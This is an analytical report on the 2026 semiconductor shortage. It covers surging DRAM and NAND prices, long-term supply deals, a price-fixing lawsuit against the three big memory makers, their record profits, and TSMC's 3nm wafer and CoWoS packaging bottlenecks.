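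According to Counterpoint figures reported in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year before, while shipments were up only about 4%. If both figures cover the same year, the average price rose to 4.5 times its earlier level (4.69 ÷ 1.04). TrendForce's quarterly changes imply 5.0 to 5.7 times for conventional DRAM over the same period. The two results are consistent because Counterpoint's total includes HBM. The 4% figure is hard to reconcile with Micron's forecast that industry shipments would grow by a percentage in the low 20s in 2026, but even if shipments had grown 20%, the average price would have risen to 3.9 times its earlier level.

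Samsung seems to be an exception, since its average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the mid-40s in the second quarter, well below the 58–63% that TrendForce forecast for conventional DRAM.

HBM probably explains much of the difference, because Samsung's average covers everything it sells. HBM, especially the older HBM3e, was cheaper than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint analysis in ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. If HBM made up a fifth of a maker's DRAM revenue and its price did not change, a 60% rise in all other DRAM prices would raise the average by 48%. Selling more HBM3e also no longer raised the average much. HBM3e cost more than four times as much as DDR5 in mid-2025, but conventional DRAM rose to between 4.4 and 4.8 times its old price by the second quarter of 2026, which would have closed most or all of that gap.

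Samsung's average price had also risen faster than SK Hynix's or Micron's in the first quarter, according to TrendForce, leaving less room for a further jump in the spring. Samsung's DRAM revenue still grew by 63.4% in the second quarter. Since its average price rose by about 45%, it must have shipped around 13% more bits.

### How the largest buyers secured supply

Cloud providers competed for memory by bidding high, and some also placed open-ended orders, in which the buyer offers to take whatever the maker can deliver instead of naming a quantity. These orders remove the maker's risk of producing too much, but they also make demand impossible to count because they have no upper limit.

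In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix covering up to 900,000 wafers a month, which news reports put at about 40% of the world's DRAM output. In a letter of intent, the parties normally state their plans and leave price, quantity and delivery dates to later contracts. The 900,000 wafers were a production target. OpenAI had not placed a firm order for them, and the makers had not guaranteed to deliver them.

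The letters could still affect the market because rival buyers could not know how much of the 40% would turn into real orders, and waiting to find out was risky. If a quarter of it did, OpenAI would take 10% of world output, more than Gartner's estimate of the whole shortfall.

Long-term agreements are firmer. The buyer reserves part of a memory maker's future output, sometimes paying for some of it in advance, which protects the buyer from running out. The maker gets customers for a fab before it opens, and any prepayment helps fund construction. In January 2026 cloud providers and server makers were still negotiating one-year agreements. By July several American cloud providers had signed multi-year agreements that limited how much memory makers could raise prices.

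TrendForce estimated that, by December, price ceilings covered nearly half of the volume purchased. In September, long-term agreements covered 60–70% of capacity at the three big makers, so some of these agreements probably guarantee supply without capping the price.

When contracts limit price increases for some buyers, other buyers face steeper increases. Suppose half of all conventional DRAM is under contracts that allow no increase in the fourth quarter. For the average price to rise by 10–15%, everyone else must pay 20–30% more. If the contracts allow a 5% increase, the others still pay 15–25% more. TrendForce predicted in July that server memory price increases would fall mainly on customers without such agreements, and on extra memory that customers with agreements bought outside them.

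After signing their agreements, North American cloud providers placed large additional orders for server memory modules, which TrendForce identified as the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter. The companies best protected against high prices were therefore also driving them up. The agreements' effect on memory makers can also change quickly. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* attributes SK Hynix's slower price growth to its long-term contracts, but in the third quarter, SK Hynix's average price rose faster than Samsung's or Micron's because of steep increases for cloud customers.

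Some of this memory went into storage at American cloud providers, as a CPU shortage slowed server assembly in the second quarter. The providers kept buying because memory makers had told customers roughly how much they could supply in 2027. TrendForce estimated from this that the supply of server memory modules would grow by only 15–20% in bits, much more slowly than shipments of server CPUs. Stockpiling was a sensible response, but it took memory away from companies that needed it immediately.

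### What was left for smaller buyers

TrendForce had lowered its estimate of PC makers' demand by the end of March, but PC makers still received less memory than they ordered because memory makers cut shipments to them at the same time. Memory makers also cut shipments to module makers, which buy DRAM chips, mount them on small circuit boards and sell these to PC makers, shops and small businesses. PC makers that had received a low share of their orders had to buy the rest at higher prices, either from memory makers or from module makers that were short of chips themselves.

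TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) noted in April that supply to second-tier phone brands was also limited and that DRAM makers might tighten it further in the second half of the year. In July TrendForce expected the makers to deliver the volumes they had contracted to supply to PC companies and module makers for 2026, but little beyond that.

Companies that sell cheap devices were the least able to absorb higher memory prices. By March, the memory in some low-cost consumer products cost more than the products sold for. Module makers had the same problem with USB drives and memory cards, because shoppers would not pay enough to cover the price of the NAND inside. Module makers bought less, and memory makers gave them the lowest priority for the remaining supply.

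Taiwan's smaller memory makers filled part of the gap. Nanya, Winbond and Powerchip still produce older types such as DDR4, and Nanya's DRAM revenue rose by 59.9% in the third quarter. But TrendForce did not expect their new capacity to fully offset the larger makers' withdrawal. In September, Han wrote in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (2026) that the imbalance would worsen in 2027 as makers signed more long-term agreements. These agreements reserve output that small buyers could otherwise bid for.

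### The charge that makers hold back supply

Seventeen consumers and small businesses from five American states sued the three big memory makers on June 25, 2026, in a proposed class action alleging that the makers had agreed to keep conventional DRAM scarce. According to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026), the complaint begins with the production cuts of late 2022 and early 2023, then covers the shift to HBM and the three makers' decisions between April and June 2025 to wind down DDR4. The plaintiffs say prices rose by 697% in 18 months while none of the three meaningfully expanded conventional capacity. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand.

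The industry has a record of price-fixing. The US Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of DRAM makers in 2002. Several companies and twelve individuals pleaded guilty and paid more than $730 million in fines, according to the Delaware Attorney General's *Attorney General Carl C. Danberg Announces Lawsuit Against DRAM Manufacturers* (2006). Micron cooperated in exchange for amnesty. In a later civil suit, buyers accused the same three makers of restricting supply from 2016 to 2018, but a federal appeals court upheld the suit's dismissal in 2022.

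There is also good evidence that makers limited some supplies in 2026. TrendForce reported in March that makers were restricting sales of solid-state drives for laptops and other PCs to keep prices up. In July it attributed rising prices for consumer DRAM partly to "disciplined production cuts" by the leading makers. In October, Han said they were still restricting shipments even as price increases slowed.

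In their defense, the makers say they lack factory space, and SK Group's chairman had already blamed the shortage on too little wafer capacity. Inventory data partly supports this. TrendForce found DRAM inventories at historic lows in the second quarter, so the makers were not holding large stocks of finished chips. Fabs take years to build, so output in 2026 also depended on decisions made in 2023 or earlier, when prices had collapsed and expansion looked unwise. But low inventories don't show whether the makers chose to build too little, or whether they moved more wafers to HBM than they would have without an understanding among them.

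Memory makers may not have needed an agreement to keep supply short. In Gartner's forecast, a 6.3% shortfall goes with a price 2.25 times the old level. A maker with a third of the market would sell about 31 of the 94 units supplied for every 100 demanded. If it could add the missing 6 units and this returned the price to its old level, it would sell 37 units at a price of 1 instead of 31 at 2.25, and its revenue would fall by almost half. Each maker therefore has a selfish reason to expand slowly, at least as long as it expects its rivals to do the same. This is bad for buyers, but US antitrust law allows competitors in a concentrated market to watch one another and act alike, provided they have not agreed to do so.

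The three companies asked the court to dismiss the suit as a "repackaged version" of the failed one, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*. Judge Noël Wise refused on November 14. The judge accepted some of their arguments, including that the move to HBM was not suspicious in itself because HBM was more profitable when the move began. But the judge found that other conduct, including their failure to expand when prices were at record highs and their almost simultaneous exit from DDR4, made an agreement between them plausible enough for the case to continue.

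The judge gave particular weight to an allegation that all three makers began asking customers nearly identical vetting questions in January 2026. The companies pointed to booming AI demand, but the judge replied that the boom had begun years earlier and so could not explain the timing. A better explanation for the timing is that contract prices were then rising at the fastest rate on record, and makers had to work out which orders were real. That would explain why each of them started vetting customers that winter, but not why they would ask nearly the same questions.

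At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the ruling does not establish that the makers conspired. The plaintiffs have no direct evidence of an agreement. The companies have until December 7, 2026, to answer the complaint, and the first case management conference is on January 12, 2027.

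## Record profits at Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron

Almost all the extra money buyers paid for memory in 2026 became profit, because the chips cost little more to produce than before. By the third quarter, 80% of SK Hynix's revenue was operating profit, the amount left after production, research and administration costs but before interest and tax.

### Results from April to October

SK Hynix (2026) reported on April 23 that it made an operating profit of 37.6 trillion won ($25.4 billion) on revenue of 52.6 trillion won in the first quarter. The profit was five times that of a year earlier, and the margin had risen from 42% to 72%. Samsung (2026) followed on April 30 with an operating profit of 57.2 trillion won, 53.7 trillion of it from chips. Its chip division had a margin of about 66%, but that includes a foundry and a business that designs phone processors and image sensors. Both are much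 less profitable than memory, so Samsung's margin on memory alone was probably higher.

SK Hynix's margin was well above the 58% at TSMC, which the industry widely treats as its benchmark for profitability, according to The Korea Times. TSMC makes chips to each customer's design and changes its prices gradually. Memory from different makers, by contrast, is largely interchangeable, so every maker can charge what the most desperate buyers will pay during a shortage but loses that pricing power in a glut.

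Micron's fiscal year ends around the start of September, so its quarters don't match the calendar. In the one closest to the first quarter of 2026, which ended on February 26, Micron had revenue of $23.9 billion and an operating margin of 67.6%, according to its *Record results and outlook reflect strategic value of memory in AI era* (2026). TrendForce's *SK hynix Reports 5x 1Q26 Profit Surge* (2026) ranked that margin below SK Hynix's 72%, but Micron's quarter included December, before the steepest price increases, and left out March. Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* (2025) had noted a similar mismatch in the previous quarter, which ended in November, before December's increases.

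Adding two-thirds of Micron's winter quarter to one-third of the next gives a rough estimate of 74% for its January to March margin, slightly higher than SK Hynix's. Micron (2026) reported a margin of 80.4% for the later quarter.

The third-quarter figures below come from Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) and Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026). Micron's summer-quarter figures come from 박's *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (2026). SK Hynix's second-quarter revenue is estimated from its profit and margin.

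| Maker | Months of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung (chips only) | January–March | 81.7 trillion won | 53.7 trillion won | 66% |
| Samsung (chips only) | July–September | 147.1 trillion won | 106.5 trillion won | 72% |
| SK Hynix | January–March | 52.6 trillion won | 37.6 trillion won | 72% |
| SK Hynix | April–June | About 80 trillion won | 60.5 trillion won | 76% |
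| SK Hynix | July–September | 104.6 trillion won | 83.3 trillion won | 80% |
| Micron | December 2025–February | $23.9 billion | $16.1 billion | 68% |
| Micron | March–May | $41.5 billion | $33.3 billion | 80% |
| Micron | June–August | $54.2 billion | $43.8 billion | 81% |

Samsung as a whole made 107.4 trillion won in the third quarter. Businesses outside the chip division contributed only 0.9 trillion of that, partly because the phone business was losing money.

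The Korean companies' profits also grew faster in dollars than in won, because the won strengthened. SK Hynix's third-quarter operating profit was 2.2 times its first-quarter level in won and about 2.5 times in dollars.

### How much came from price and how much from volume

Micron's accounts provide the clearest evidence that higher prices drove the profit. Its revenue rose by $27.8 billion between the quarter ending in November 2025 and the one ending in May 2026. The cost of the goods it sold, which covers materials, factory wages and the wear on its machines, rose by only $0.4 billion, to $6.4 billion. Research and other expenses also grew slightly, leaving about 98% of the extra revenue as operating profit.

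Analysts can't rule out a large increase in volume from costs alone. They also need to count the bits, because denser processes let a maker get more bits from each wafer for about the same money.

NAND flash revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 400% higher than a year earlier, while bit shipments were up 14%, according to Counterpoint's *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026). The average price per bit was therefore about 4.4 times as high as a year earlier (5 ÷ 1.14).

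DRAM prices more likely rose about 3.9-fold over the year than the 4.5-fold that Counterpoint's figures seem to imply. The lower estimate assumes that shipments grew by 20% in bits, and the higher one assumes only about 4%. But 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) gives the 4% as growth over the previous quarter, not the year, which removes the apparent conflict with Micron's shipment forecast.

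Total DRAM revenue rose from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), to more than $192 billion a year later, according to Evertiq. Selling 20% more bits at the old prices would have added only about $8 billion of the roughly $151 billion increase.

Revenue grew 24.5% in the quarter, so the 4% figure implies that the average price rose by about 20% in three months, roughly twice what TrendForce had estimated.

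TechRadar reported that the average price of all DRAM was by then $1.90 per gigabit. At that price, the 16 gigabytes of memory in an ordinary laptop would cost about $243. MS Hwang, a research director at Counterpoint, recalled prices of 20 to 30 cents per gigabit, which would put the same memory at $26 to $38.

A maker's average price can rise because it sells more expensive products, even if buyers pay no more for the same ones. SK Hynix's NAND shipments were broadly flat in the third quarter, but its average price rose by a percentage in the low 20s as it sold more drives for data centers, according to Choi. China's YMTC, which sells little to server makers, shipped 16% of the industry's NAND bits but received only 13% of the revenue. Some of the year's increase in NAND prices therefore came from changes in what makers sold, but these can hardly explain most of a fourfold rise.

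### Where the money came from

Conventional DRAM produced most of the growth in 2026, although HBM had first made memory companies central to the AI boom. In the third quarter, HBM revenue nearly doubled from a year earlier. DDR revenue rose 500% and low-power LPDDR revenue rose almost 400%, according to Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell as a result.

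AI still drove much of this growth. Counterpoint attributed it to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and need more CPU work than a simple chatbot does. Cloud AI systems had gone from four GPUs for each CPU to two, and each CPU needs its own memory. Each CPU in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack has 1.5 terabytes, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

HBM may contribute more to profits in 2027. In June it was selling for about the same price as conventional DRAM, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*. By the end of September, 박 reported, Micron had contracts for most of its 2027 HBM output at much higher prices and expected the profitability gap between HBM and conventional DRAM to narrow.

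Buyers outside data centers also paid a great deal. Micron's two data center units brought in $34.3 billion of its $54.2 billion in revenue from June to August. The other $19.9 billion came from its units for phones, PCs, cars and industrial equipment, and was more than the whole company's revenue of $11.3 billion a year earlier.

Micron's gross margin, which subtracts only production costs, was 90% in its phone and PC unit and 83% in the unit that sells memory to the largest cloud customers, according to 财联社's *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026). The phone and PC unit's margin had been 15% in the quarter to February 2025. Phone and PC makers were paying far more in total for a shrinking supply. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* noted that the phone and PC unit was the only Micron unit to ship less memory that quarter.

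TrendForce estimated that memory would account for 47% of cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and forecast 68% for 2027. These figures cover DRAM and NAND flash together, and TrendForce's discussion of them includes HBM, but TrendForce doesn't list the providers or define exactly what it counts as memory spending.

The definition matters most for HBM, because cloud providers usually buy it from NVIDIA as part of a finished GPU, and NVIDIA pays the memory maker. If TrendForce counts the price NVIDIA charges for the memory, NVIDIA keeps part of the 47%. If it counts what NVIDIA pays, the memory makers receive all of it except any markup by server assemblers.

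The 2027 forecast also implies that the providers would more than double their spending on memory while spending about 9% less on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment. TrendForce expected total capital spending to grow by 50% that year. For every $100 that the providers spend in 2026, $47 goes to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 going to memory and $48 to everything else. Such a cut is hard to believe, because memory is of little use without processors.

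For that to happen, the providers would have to pay 80–90% more per bit, on average, than in 2026, if their whole memory supply grew by the 15–20% that TrendForce expected for server modules. By TrendForce's figures for conventional DRAM, prices at the end of 2026 were already about a quarter above the year's average, so part of that increase had happened. For the rest, prices would have to rise much more in 2027 than TrendForce was predicting. The 47% estimate is more believable because most of the year's price increases had already taken place by August.

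Customers also paid in advance. Micron's long-term contract liabilities, which are payments received for memory it will deliver more than a year later, rose from $0.6 billion in late May to $12.9 billion in early September. Its operating cash flow for the quarter was about $10 billion higher than analysts had expected, and these prepayments may explain all of the difference.

### Where the money went

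All three companies are spending more on fabs, but their income has grown faster than they can build, so lack of money is no longer a reason to expand slowly. Micron's capital spending, after government subsidies, was $5.0 billion in the quarter to February, $7.1 billion in the quarter to May and about $10.8 billion from June to August. That spending fell from 42% of the cash from its operations to 28% and then to about 24%.

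SK Hynix said its 2026 investment would rise significantly to expand production at its new Cheongju fab, prepare the Yongin site and buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. In June, SK Hynix and Samsung announced a joint plan to invest 800 trillion won in a new chipmaking hub in southwestern South Korea, according to Fortune's *Samsung reports record $80.5 billion quarterly profit as AI chip demand surges* (2026). At their third-quarter rate, the two companies' combined chip profits would equal that sum in just over a year.

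Micron used some of its cash to cut its long-term debt from $14.0 billion in August 2025 to $5.1 billion in May 2026. SK Hynix had 54.3 trillion won in cash and 19.3 trillion won in debt at the end of March.

SK Hynix plans to return a much larger share of its profit to shareholders than Micron has. It plans to return about 100 trillion won for 2026, Nam reported, which is more than half of its operating profit for the first nine months. At least 30 trillion won will be cash dividends, and more than 60 trillion will go to buying back and canceling shares, which gives each remaining share a larger claim on future profits. Micron raised its quarterly dividend by 30% in March, but only to 15 cents a share. In the nine months to May, it spent about $1.1 billion on dividends and its share repurchase program, or 2.3% of its net profit.

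Half of SK Hynix's third-quarter dividend comes from gains on its investment in Kioxia, the Japanese NAND maker. Such gains may also explain why the company's first-quarter net profit, 40.3 trillion won, was higher than its operating profit, even though net profit is counted after tax.

Under a wage agreement from September 2025, SK Hynix set aside 10% of its annual operating profit for employee bonuses and removed the cap on them. For the third quarter of 2026 alone, that would be about 8 trillion won. Bonuses count as a cost, so they probably account for much of the rise in SK Hynix's total costs, from about 13 trillion won in the third quarter of 2025 to 21 trillion a year later.

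### Why shares did not always rise on record results

Micron reported revenue and profit above analysts' forecasts on September 30. Its shares rose about 2% in after-hours trading, then slipped below their closing price, according to 财联社. The shares had risen more than 13% after the previous quarter's results.

Micron's shares had already gained 273% since the start of the year as investors anticipated a record quarter, so only a surprise could move the price much. The company's forecast of $61.5 billion in revenue for the next quarter was a pleasant surprise. However, it forecast an adjusted gross margin of 86.25%, below both the 87.0% it had just reported and the 86.7% that analysts expected. The drop was small, but investors watching for the peak of a boom had some reason to notice it.

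Further price increases also raise profit by a smaller percentage when a company's margin is already high. Micron's operating margin was 22% in the quarter to February 2025, so a 10% price increase with no change in costs would have raised its operating profit by about 45%. At a margin of 81%, the same increase would raise profit by only 12%.

A fall in prices could still greatly reduce profits. Micron's total costs from June to August were about $10.5 billion. If its prices had been half as high, with the same sales volume and costs, its operating profit would have fallen from $43.8 billion to about $16.6 billion. At a quarter of the actual prices, close to their level a year earlier, the profit would have been about $3 billion. Investors in memory companies therefore have to judge how long prices can stay high, and they can learn little about that from a record quarter.

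Analysts disagreed about the outlook. TechInsights expected Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to generate about $300 billion in free cash flow (cash left after investment) from DRAM in 2026, about 65% more than in the whole previous decade. It expected another $1 trillion over the following two years. But Fortune reported that some analysts doubted whether spending on AI would pay off, and that South Korea's central bank had warned that the country's dependence on chips could deepen the damage from an AI downturn. SK Hynix presented its plan for shareholders partly as a response to a share price that had not kept up with its earnings.

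Long-term agreements could reassure investors. SK Hynix said its agreements with 14 large cloud providers covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. But such agreements protect a memory maker's profits in a glut only if they set a minimum price and buyers honor it, because a price cap alone protects the buyer.

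## The bottleneck in 3nm wafers and CoWoS packaging

TSMC also had more orders in 2026 than it could fill, but it did not charge as much as buyers would have paid. When an analyst asked in July about the memory makers' much higher margins, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, replied that customers could not survive a sudden price rise of four or five times (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026) reports that the company had raised wafer prices by just over 5% by March. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) cites press sources that expected another increase of up to 15% for 3nm wafers in the second half of the year. Together, the two increases would come to about 21%, in a year when contract prices for conventional DRAM roughly quadrupled.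 Because TSMC's prices were so far below what buyers would pay, chips went to the companies that had reserved capacity early.

On April 30, TrendForce described one bottleneck in 3nm and 2nm wafers and another in advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. The packaging shortage had also spread to packaging equipment, substrates (the boards under the chips) and substrate materials.

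### How demand met on one process

Until late 2025 most AI chips came from TSMC's 4nm process, while 3nm mainly served phones and PCs. Chip designers routinely change to a newer process every few years to get faster chips that use less power. The 3nm bottleneck arose because AI designers moved to 3nm before the makers of high-end phone and PC processors had left for 2nm in large numbers, so both groups needed 3nm wafers at the same time.

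*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists NVIDIA's Rubin, Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X among the chips new to 3nm. They joined chips from Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel, which were already using 3nm for phones and laptops. The CPUs and several of the networking chips in NVIDIA's newest racks also use 3nm, so each rack takes more 3nm capacity than its GPUs alone.

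SemiAnalysis estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, leaving 14% for all other uses. Phone makers had already planned to move some of their chips to 2nm, but Chiam and colleagues thought the shortage was speeding up that move.

### Why designs cannot move to Samsung or Intel

Samsung and Intel also offer advanced processes to outside customers, but TrendForce judged that both still trailed TSMC at 3nm. Companies settle most designs one to three years ahead, so a customer that ran short in 2026 had in effect chosen its supplier between 2023 and 2025.

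A foundry gives designers a kit for its own process, with rules for the size and spacing of transistors and wires and a library of ready-made circuits. Engineers lay out billions of transistors to suit that kit. If they change foundries, they can keep the description of what the chip computes, but they must redo the layout, recheck the timing and power use, order new masks (the stencils that print the circuits) and make test chips. Two processes called 3nm can differ a great deal, and Samsung's uses a different type of transistor from TSMC's.

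Wei, repeating a customer's line, told analysts in July that choosing a foundry is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven" and that the process takes about five years. His estimate is longer than TrendForce's one to three years because it includes the time to learn the technology, prepare capacity and increase production. Wei has an interest in customers believing it. Tesla splits its AI5 and AI6 chips between Samsung and TSMC, so a company can use two foundries if it plans to from the start and pays for the extra design work, but this doesn't help a company that has one finished design and too few wafers.

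### How many chips fit on a wafer

AI chips use up 3nm capacity quickly because they are so large. A common approximation for the number of dies on a wafer is

πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the round edge.

For a wafer 300 mm across and a die of 800 mm², close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, the first term is 88.4 and the second is 23.6, which leaves about 65 dies. For a die of 100 mm², roughly the size of a phone processor, the terms are 706.9 and 66.6, which leaves about 640. The large die has eight times the area, but the wafer holds only about a tenth as many because large dies waste more space at the wafer's edge.

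Defects widen the difference. If a wafer had an average of one randomly placed defect per 1,000 mm², about 45% of the large dies and 90% of the small ones would have none, leaving roughly 29 perfect large dies or 580 perfect small ones. In practice, AI chip companies lose fewer dies than this because they sell many damaged ones with the faulty parts switched off.

When expensive memory reduces phone sales, phone makers need fewer processors, and TSMC can give the spare wafers to AI customers. Chiam and colleagues put phone makers' use of 3nm wafers at 437,000 in 2026. They estimated that moving a quarter of those to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, provided there was enough memory and packaging for them.

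That works out to only about six GPUs per wafer. A Rubin GPU has two large dies, so the 65 dies on a wafer would make 32 GPUs if all of them worked. Defects and the 3nm CPUs and networking chips that go with each GPU explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, so the SemiAnalysis estimate looks low. Depending on which figure is used, each extra GPU takes wafer capacity that could have made between 20 and 100 phone processors.

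### How CoWoS joins the chips

Each Rubin GPU connects to its eight stacks of HBM4 memory through more than 16,000 data lines. The wiring on an ordinary circuit board is far too coarse to fit that many. CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate, places a layer of very fine wiring, called an interposer, under both the GPU and the memory.

TSMC first tests the GPU dies, because one bad die can ruin a package full of expensive memory, and then cuts them from their wafer. It makes the interposers on another 300 mm wafer. In CoWoS-S, the basic version, an interposer is a piece of silicon with metal wiring on top and copper-filled holes that run through to the underside.

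In the chip-on-wafer step, machines solder the GPU dies and HBM stacks to the uncut interposer wafer through thousands of microscopic bumps. They fill the gaps with resin, grind down the underside of the wafer until the copper shows, add larger bumps and cut the wafer into modules. In the on-substrate step, they solder each module to a substrate, a stiff board with many layers of wiring that spreads the connections far enough apart for the server's circuit board. Finally, they add a lid and test the package.

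TSMC counts CoWoS capacity in interposer wafers per month, so larger interposers mean fewer packages from the same capacity. The industry measures interposers in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, about 858 mm². The biggest CoWoS packages in mass production in May measured 5.5 reticles, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. That is about 4,700 mm², of which two 800 mm² dies would cover about a third. The HBM stacks take up much of the rest.

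Nine square interposers of that size just fit on a wafer, in three rows of three. TSMC plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with room for 20 HBM stacks. Each interposer would cover about 12,000 mm², and a wafer would hold three at most. Four would not fit because a two-by-two block would measure 310 mm from corner to corner, and the wafer is 300 mm across.

TSMC also said at its May symposium that demand for AI accelerator wafers would grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 82% a year. It expected CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. Packaging capacity has therefore grown about as fast as demand for AI wafers, but the packages have also been getting bigger.

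The shortage has changed the design of future chips. NVIDIA had planned to put four dies of its next GPU, Rubin Ultra, on one interposer. It switched to two partly because CoWoS was expensive and scarce, according to Counterpoint Research, and partly because of concerns about warping and reticle size limits.

### How much TSMC can make

TSMC could process about 130,000 3nm wafers a month in early 2026 and 160,000–175,000 in the second quarter, according to the press report that TrendForce summarized in May. This is consistent with Zeng's March target of 165,000. Zeng's CoWoS target was 125,000 wafers a month. TrendForce said in April that TSMC planned to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60% by 2027, which would bring it above 200,000 wafers a month if the increase is measured from Zeng's target.

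TSMC's accounts offer a rough check on the 3nm figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Total revenue | 3nm share of wafer revenue | 5nm share | 2nm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $35.9 billion | 25% | 36% | None reported |
| Second | $40.2 billion | 30% | 33% | 3% |
| Third | $46.7 billion | 33% | 28% | 8% |

If wafers made up a steady share of total revenue, sales of 3nm wafers rose by about 34% from the first quarter to the second, near the top of the reported range of 23–35% for capacity growth. Sales rose another 28% in the third quarter. A 15% price increase would account for about half of that, leaving an increase of about 11% in the number of wafers.

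TSMC gained some of the extra capacity in its existing buildings by converting 5nm machines to 3nm work and sharing some production steps among its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines. Chiam and colleagues expected the 3nm lines to run at more than 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. Like the memory makers, TSMC could not install many more machines because it had run out of cleanroom space. Chiam and colleagues argued that the AI boom had surprised the company, since its yearly investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

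TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a process once it reached the planned size. It dropped that policy for 3nm in April, when it announced three more fabs, according to the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). One in Tainan, Taiwan, will begin volume production in the first half of 2027 and one in Japan in 2028. TSMC had already finished the building for the third, in Arizona, and planned to start production there in the second half of 2027. Wei said a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full production.

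TrendForce expected the world's 3nm capacity to overtake 5nm and 4nm capacity by the end of 2026 and to rank second only to the much older 28nm process in 2027.

### What early reservations did for NVIDIA

According to TrendForce's April release, NVIDIA was among the first to see that capacity was tightening. It reserved large amounts of 4nm and 3nm wafers, CoWoS packaging, HBM, solid-state drives, circuit boards, substrates and the special glass cloth that substrates contain. Google and other large companies also had strong demand but were slower to secure critical components, and the resulting shortages held back their products.

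NVIDIA gained so much because it reserved every input it needed. A company with wafers for 100 chips, packaging for 90 and substrates for 70 can ship only 70. It has paid for wafers it cannot use yet, while the substrates it lacks go to a rival that booked them earlier.

Google's TPU v7 was in production on 3nm in 2025, before NVIDIA's and Amazon's 3nm chips, Chiam and colleagues noted. A late design therefore can't explain Google's shortage, though missing components can. TrendForce gave no figure for the number of chips Google lost.

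"We do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers," TSMC's Wei said in April. SemiAnalysis called the company a "kingmaker" and wrote that it was clearly putting AI customers ahead of consumer electronics. Wei's comments in July partly support this, because he said TSMC was working with customers to allocate wafers among CPUs, GPUs and other AI chips. Even a strict first-come, first-served rule would favor a company like NVIDIA, which can commit billions of dollars years in advance.

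TSMC also has to judge how much of the demand is real. Wei believed that each customer was telling the truth about its needs, but warned that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive plans to win a larger share of the same market. The company checks whether data centers have the buildings and racks for its chips. By October it was sending teams to inspect construction and power supplies in the United States, Wallstreetcn reported. Memory makers also have to work out how much of their orders is padding.

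### Glass cloth and substrates

The core of a substrate is resin reinforced with woven glass. Silicon barely expands when heated, so if the substrate beneath it expands much more, the package warps during soldering and the joints can crack. The best material for preventing this is T-glass, a cloth that expands by only 2.8 parts per million per degree Celsius, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026). Silicon expands by almost the same amount.

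The Japanese company Nittobo makes about 90% of the world's T-glass. According to TrendForce, larger packages need larger substrates, and substrate makers are adding layers and also doubling the T-glass in the core to keep the substrates flat. If a substrate is 50% larger and its core has twice as much glass for its size, it needs three times as much glass in total. Rubin's substrate is larger than its predecessor's and has more layers.

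Nittobo is tripling capacity at its Fukushima plant, but TrendForce did not expect any new output before mid-2027. Tom's Hardware reported in January that Apple was competing with NVIDIA, Google and Amazon for the cloth and had sent staff to Japan to secure more.

The finished substrates were scarce as well. Counterpoint Research expected prices for the type used under large processors, called ABF after the insulating film between its layers, to rise by 3–5% a quarter in the first half of 2026. It estimated a shortfall of 20%, with no newly built plants before 2027. These price increases are much smaller than those for memory, but if TSMC expands CoWoS by 60% and the supply of substrates grows more slowly, substrates will limit how many processors can be packaged.

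### Other companies that package AI chips

Specialists such as Amkor and SPIL, a subsidiary of Taiwan's ASE, can do some of the packaging. NVIDIA used Amkor to package H200 GPUs meant for China, according to Chiam and colleagues. TSMC mainly outsources products with simpler wiring, TrendForce reported, and equipment suppliers expected ASE to more than triple its CoWoS capacity to 20,000–25,000 wafers a month.

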